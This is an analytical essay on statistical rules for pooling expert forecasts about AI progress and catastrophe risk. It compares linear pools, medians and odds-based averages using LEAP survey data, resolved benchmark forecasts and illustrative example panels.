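Experts' disagreement about AI seems to reflect rival theories rather than noise. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they had different views of how capable AI would become. The written reasons in LEAP also suggest rival theories. One expert saw wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI, while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". A forecast halfway between two such theories may be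 one that neither side believes.

The linear pool has a practical weakness here because LEAP asks only for quartiles, so half of each expert's probability lies below the lowest value they gave or above the highest. An expert who answers 8, 20 and 35 hasn't told the analyst how likely self-driving cars are to provide more than 70% of trips. A beta curve close to those answers gives a 2.4% chance, while a normal curve for the log odds that matches the 8 and the 35 gives 3.9%. Murphy and colleagues warn that their pools may be less reliable in the tails, which matter most for risk.

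Karger and colleagues asked for 10% and 90% quantiles, which is better, but they capped growth at 10% a year to stop outliers from dominating the variance. The 90% quantile of the AI experts' pool reached that cap in the rapid scenario, so the published pool can't show how far above the cap those experts' forecasts went.

### Two analyses of one survey

The choice of rule can also move a forecast's centre by years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Its main analysis averaged the researchers' probabilities for each year, which is a linear pool. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the answers using the median of the probabilities instead of the mean.

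| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities, machines outperform humans at every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Median of probabilities, tasks and occupations merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski replaced the mean with the median, but the reanalysis also fitted more flexible curves and merged the question about tasks with one about when machines could fully automate every occupation. Researchers gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks. In the original analysis, the average probability for occupations reached 50% only in 2116.

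I invented a panel of five researchers to show the effect of the median by itself, and chose their answers so that their mean matches the original analysis.

| Probability that machines outperform humans at every task | By 2031 | By 2047 | By 2110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Researcher 2 | 0% | 20% | 75% |
| Researcher 3 | 5% | 45% | 95% |
| Researcher 4 | 30% | 85% | 100% |
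| Researcher 5 | 65% | 95% | 100% |
| Mean | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Median | 5% | 45% | 95% |

With straight lines drawn between these points, the median reaches 20% in 2037, 50% in 2053 and 80% in 2091. The median does not reflect how strongly the two most confident researchers expect fast progress, which moves the 20% date later, or how strongly researcher 1 doubts it, which moves the 80% date earlier.

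Merging in the occupation question should push all three dates later. In the real reanalysis, the 80% date moved seven years earlier, so the narrowing from the median must have outweighed the effect of merging on that date. Both effects push the 20% date later. Part of the 26-year delay in the middle date therefore comes from combining two different questions rather than from the pooling rule.

Adamczewski rated the impact of switching the pooling rule to medians as high, but had very low confidence that the switch was an improvement. Fitting more flexible curves had minimal impact on the results, though Adamczewski had high confidence that it was an improvement.

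A newer survey gives earlier dates than the reanalysis, though for a different milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports LEAP answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the median quantiles for the year were 2039, 2050 and 2065.

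Those three years are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen. If one expert held all of these median views, the overall chance would be 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it would reach 50% in about 2057.

### A minority's warning and a single extreme answer

Suppose ten experts each use a lognormal distribution to forecast the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks in some future year, in billions of dollars. Nine give a median of 50 and a 95% quantile of 100. The tenth has a different theory of how attackers will use AI, and gives a median of 500 and a 95% quantile of 1,000.

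| Rule | Median | 95% quantile | Chance of more than 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 53 | 500 | 7% |
| Quantile average | 95 | 190 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Logarithmic pool, weights of 1/10 | 63 | 126 | 1 in 175,000 |
| Median of the quantiles | 50 | 100 | Practically zero |

The tenth expert thinks there is a 70% chance that damage will exceed 400, which adds 7 percentage points to the linear pool's probability of that outcome. Quantile averaging instead shifts the whole pooled forecast up modestly. Its median is 95, but nine experts think damage will probably be lower and the tenth is almost certain it will be higher. Only the linear pool would give someone deciding how much to spend on disaster protection much information about the tenth expert's view.

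The linear pool treats a careless answer in the same way. If the tenth expert had typed an extra zero by mistake, the pool would still show a 7% chance of a disaster that nobody expected. But with equal weights, one answer can change a pooled probability by at most ten percentage points among ten experts, and by at most 0.3 points among LEAP's 339. The pooled mean of a quantity like damage has no such limit, so an analyst who uses a linear pool should report its quantiles and not rely on the mean.

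Pooling rules for yes/no events differ just as much. Suppose seven of ten experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%, and three put it at 30%.

| Panel | Mean (linear pool) | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 1%, three at 30% | 9.7% | 3.0% | 1% |
| One of the seven changes to 99% | 19.5% | 7.2% | 1% |
| One of the seven changes to 0% | 9.6% | 0% | 1% |

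The median ignores the minority and the extreme answers, so it would stay at 1% even if the three worried experts raised their estimates to 90%. The geometric mean of odds gives the minority some influence, but a single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero, which is hard to accept when nobody has the evidence to rule out a catastrophe.

Even 0.3 percentage points can matter when the probabilities are tiny. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in a 2026 LEAP survey gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if progress was slow. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. On a panel of 339, a single expert who answered 50% would add 0.15 points to the mean, almost twice the median estimate. Before publishing a mean for risks this small,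 the analyst should read the reasons behind the highest answers and ask those experts to confirm their figures.

Another reason not to multiply the experts' densities with a weight of 1 each is that they share sources, so the product would count the same evaluations of the same models ten times.

### What happened to the forecasts that have resolved

The outcomes of many short-term forecasts about AI are now known, and the table compares them with the middle forecasts of LEAP's experts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved at the time of the survey.

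| Question | Middle forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score by end of 2025 | 31% | 40% |
| FrontierMath, best score by end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), best score in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% chance | Apparently happened in September 2026 |

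The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert did not expect a score of 33% on the programming test until the end of 2030, but that GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A commenter pointed out that the test had just 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. But the forecast was too low on any reading of the data. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

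Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters underestimated revenue as well as benchmark progress. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

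A linear pool would have given these surprises more probability than the medians did, but still not much. For FrontierMath in 2027, the medians of the experts' quantiles were 38%, 55% and 70%, and the middle half of their 50% quantiles ran from 41% to 70%. Under a rough model in which each expert's uncertainty and the spread of the experts' medians are both normal on the log-odds scale, a typical expert gave a score of 94% or more about a 0.5% chance, and the linear pool gave it 2.8%. The actual outcome would still have shocked anyone relying on the pool.

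Weighting the experts differently would not have fixed this. In the same rough model, only about one expert in 500 had a median as high as 94%, so every reasonable weighted average of the experts' medians was too low. Pooling cancels errors that differ between experts, but these experts mostly made the same error.

Analysts usually correct a shared error by recalibrating, and here they could shift new forecasts towards faster progress. But the forecasters are correcting themselves too, so a correction fitted to the errors of 2025 would be too large for those who had already learned from them. Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, and reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting for this by the end of the year. In LEAP, experts who answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, raised their average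 rating by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39.

Some forecasts were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities in their own scenario of very fast progress were moving at about 65% of the forecast pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the pooled forecast from a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. A single correction for all AI questions would have made some of those forecasts worse.

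### From faster progress to higher risk

An error about the speed of AI progress carries over into forecasts of risk. The LEAP experts gave a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress. Their median estimates for 2100 were 2% and 10%.

Suppose one expert held these median views about 2100 and, for simplicity, thought that anything short of rapid progress carried the 2% risk. The overall risk would be 3.8% if the chance of rapid progress were 23%, and 6% if that chance were 50%. If a whole panel underestimates the chance of rapid progress, it will therefore underestimate the overall risk under any pooling rule.

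The 23% is the average LEAP answer from 2025, but it isn't quite a probability of rapid progress. LEAP asked what share of its panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. titotal argues in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* that respondents probably misread this question. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 23%. The LEAP team changed its wording but maintained that the issue doesn't affect its main findings. Some experts may have forecast the vote and others the progress itself, in which case pooling their answers averages two different quantities.

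Multiplying pooled answers to separate questions can also distort the result. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 50% chance and puts the risk under rapid progress at 20%, while another gives 5% and 1%. Ignoring other scenarios, their overall risks are 10% and 0.05%, which average 5.0%. If the analyst instead averages the chances of rapid progress (27.5%) and the conditional risks (10.5%) and then multiplies the averages, the result is 2.9%. It is lower because this method ignores the fact that the same expert gave both higher figures. The analyst should calculate each expert's overall risk before pooling.

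### Can short-term questions supply the weights?

The classical model needs questions with known answers, and AI forecasting now produces dozens of them. The best evidence on whether these questions would help comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 resolved questions, which covered AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons.

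Participants' accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risk. If that is right, weighting participants by accuracy would give about the same pooled estimate of existential risk as weighting them equally. There would also be little basis for unequal weights, because the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

The AI questions alone suggest a different answer. On four of them, domain experts gave the actual outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

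| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU benchmark | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each group as one forecaster and start with equal weights, updating a linear pool by Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios of these probabilities, giving odds of 65 to 1 in favour of the domain experts. But all four outcomes reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as a single piece of evidence of typical strength, the odds are only 2.8 to 1. Superforecasters keep a quarter of the weight or almost none, depending on the analyst's guess about how far the four questions overlap.

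Even a reliable ratio would measure the wrong skill. Forecasting benchmark scores requires judging how quickly AI improves, whereas forecasting a catastrophe also requires judging whether developers can control their systems and how governments will respond. Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture, so a record in one field may be a poor guide to accuracy in another.

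Questions about harm would be closer to the target. In LEAP's 2026 survey on risk, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress was slow, and $31 billion if it was rapid. An official figure will show the actual amount, but "slow" and "rapid" describe the state of AI in 2030, so nobody can tell for years which of the two forecasts to score. If the survey also asked for an unconditional forecast, analysts could use the question for calibration much sooner.

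For now, the resolved questions are most useful for checking whether the panel as a whole gives ranges that are too narrow or forecasts that are too slow. This takes less data than ranking its members.

### Discussion and simulated experts

Discussion can also improve a panel without calibration questions. In a December 2025 elicitation on AI-enabled cyber risk, experts went through a discussion protocol before their answers were aggregated, and their estimates of quantities still varied widely. Discussion can remove misunderstandings and spread private evidence, but it can't supply data that nobody has. Wide disagreement that remains after discussion is less likely to be noise, which strengthens the case for a linear pool of the experts' final private answers.

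Some analysts also use language models as simulated experts, which can answer hundreds of questions at low cost. Prompting one model to answer as a hundred different specialists is much like running it a hundred times, so pooling the answers doesn't remove the errors common to every run. The prompts may also create artificial disagreement, which would needlessly widen a linear pool. Language models are trained on published forecasts and arguments about AI, so adding them to a panel may count the human experts' views twice.

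A sensible compromise is to pool the simulated experts' forecasts separately and report the result beside the human forecast. If the analyst combines the two, the whole simulated panel should get about as much weight as one human expert until its record on resolved questions justifies more.

### The case against pooling

Some would object to publishing any pooled number for AI risk. In the panel of ten with seven experts at 1% and three at 30%, the mean of 9.7% matches no expert's forecast. It may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and it hides the reasons for the disagreement, which a policymaker could investigate. The weights are also arbitrary, since the seven-to-three split may depend on whom the organisers invited. If they had invited five from each camp, the mean would be 15.5%.

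Often a decision doesn't depend on the pooled probability. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent the catastrophe. If it costs 0.5% of the loss, all ten experts think it worth buying, and if it costs 40%, none does. The pooling rule matters only when the cost is between 1% and 30% of the loss, which are the experts' lowest and highest probabilities. Looking for options whose cost falls outside that range may be more productive than arguing about the right average.

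The objection is weaker for questions that will soon have answers. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. The experts' separate answers would have been less useful than that median, because readers would have had to choose among them. Readers also weight the experts themselves when a report doesn't pool. For example, a minister who reads ten estimates and remembers only the most frightening one gives that expert all the weight.

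If a safeguard costs 5% of the loss, it is worth buying under the mean but not under the median or the geometric mean of odds. The decision therefore depends on how much weight the three worried experts get. The linear pool at least makes that assumption visible, because its weights are the chances that each expert is right. Readers can apply their own weights only if the analyst publishes the two groups' forecasts separately. Giving the three half the weight puts the risk at 15.5%, and giving them a tenth puts it at 3.9%.
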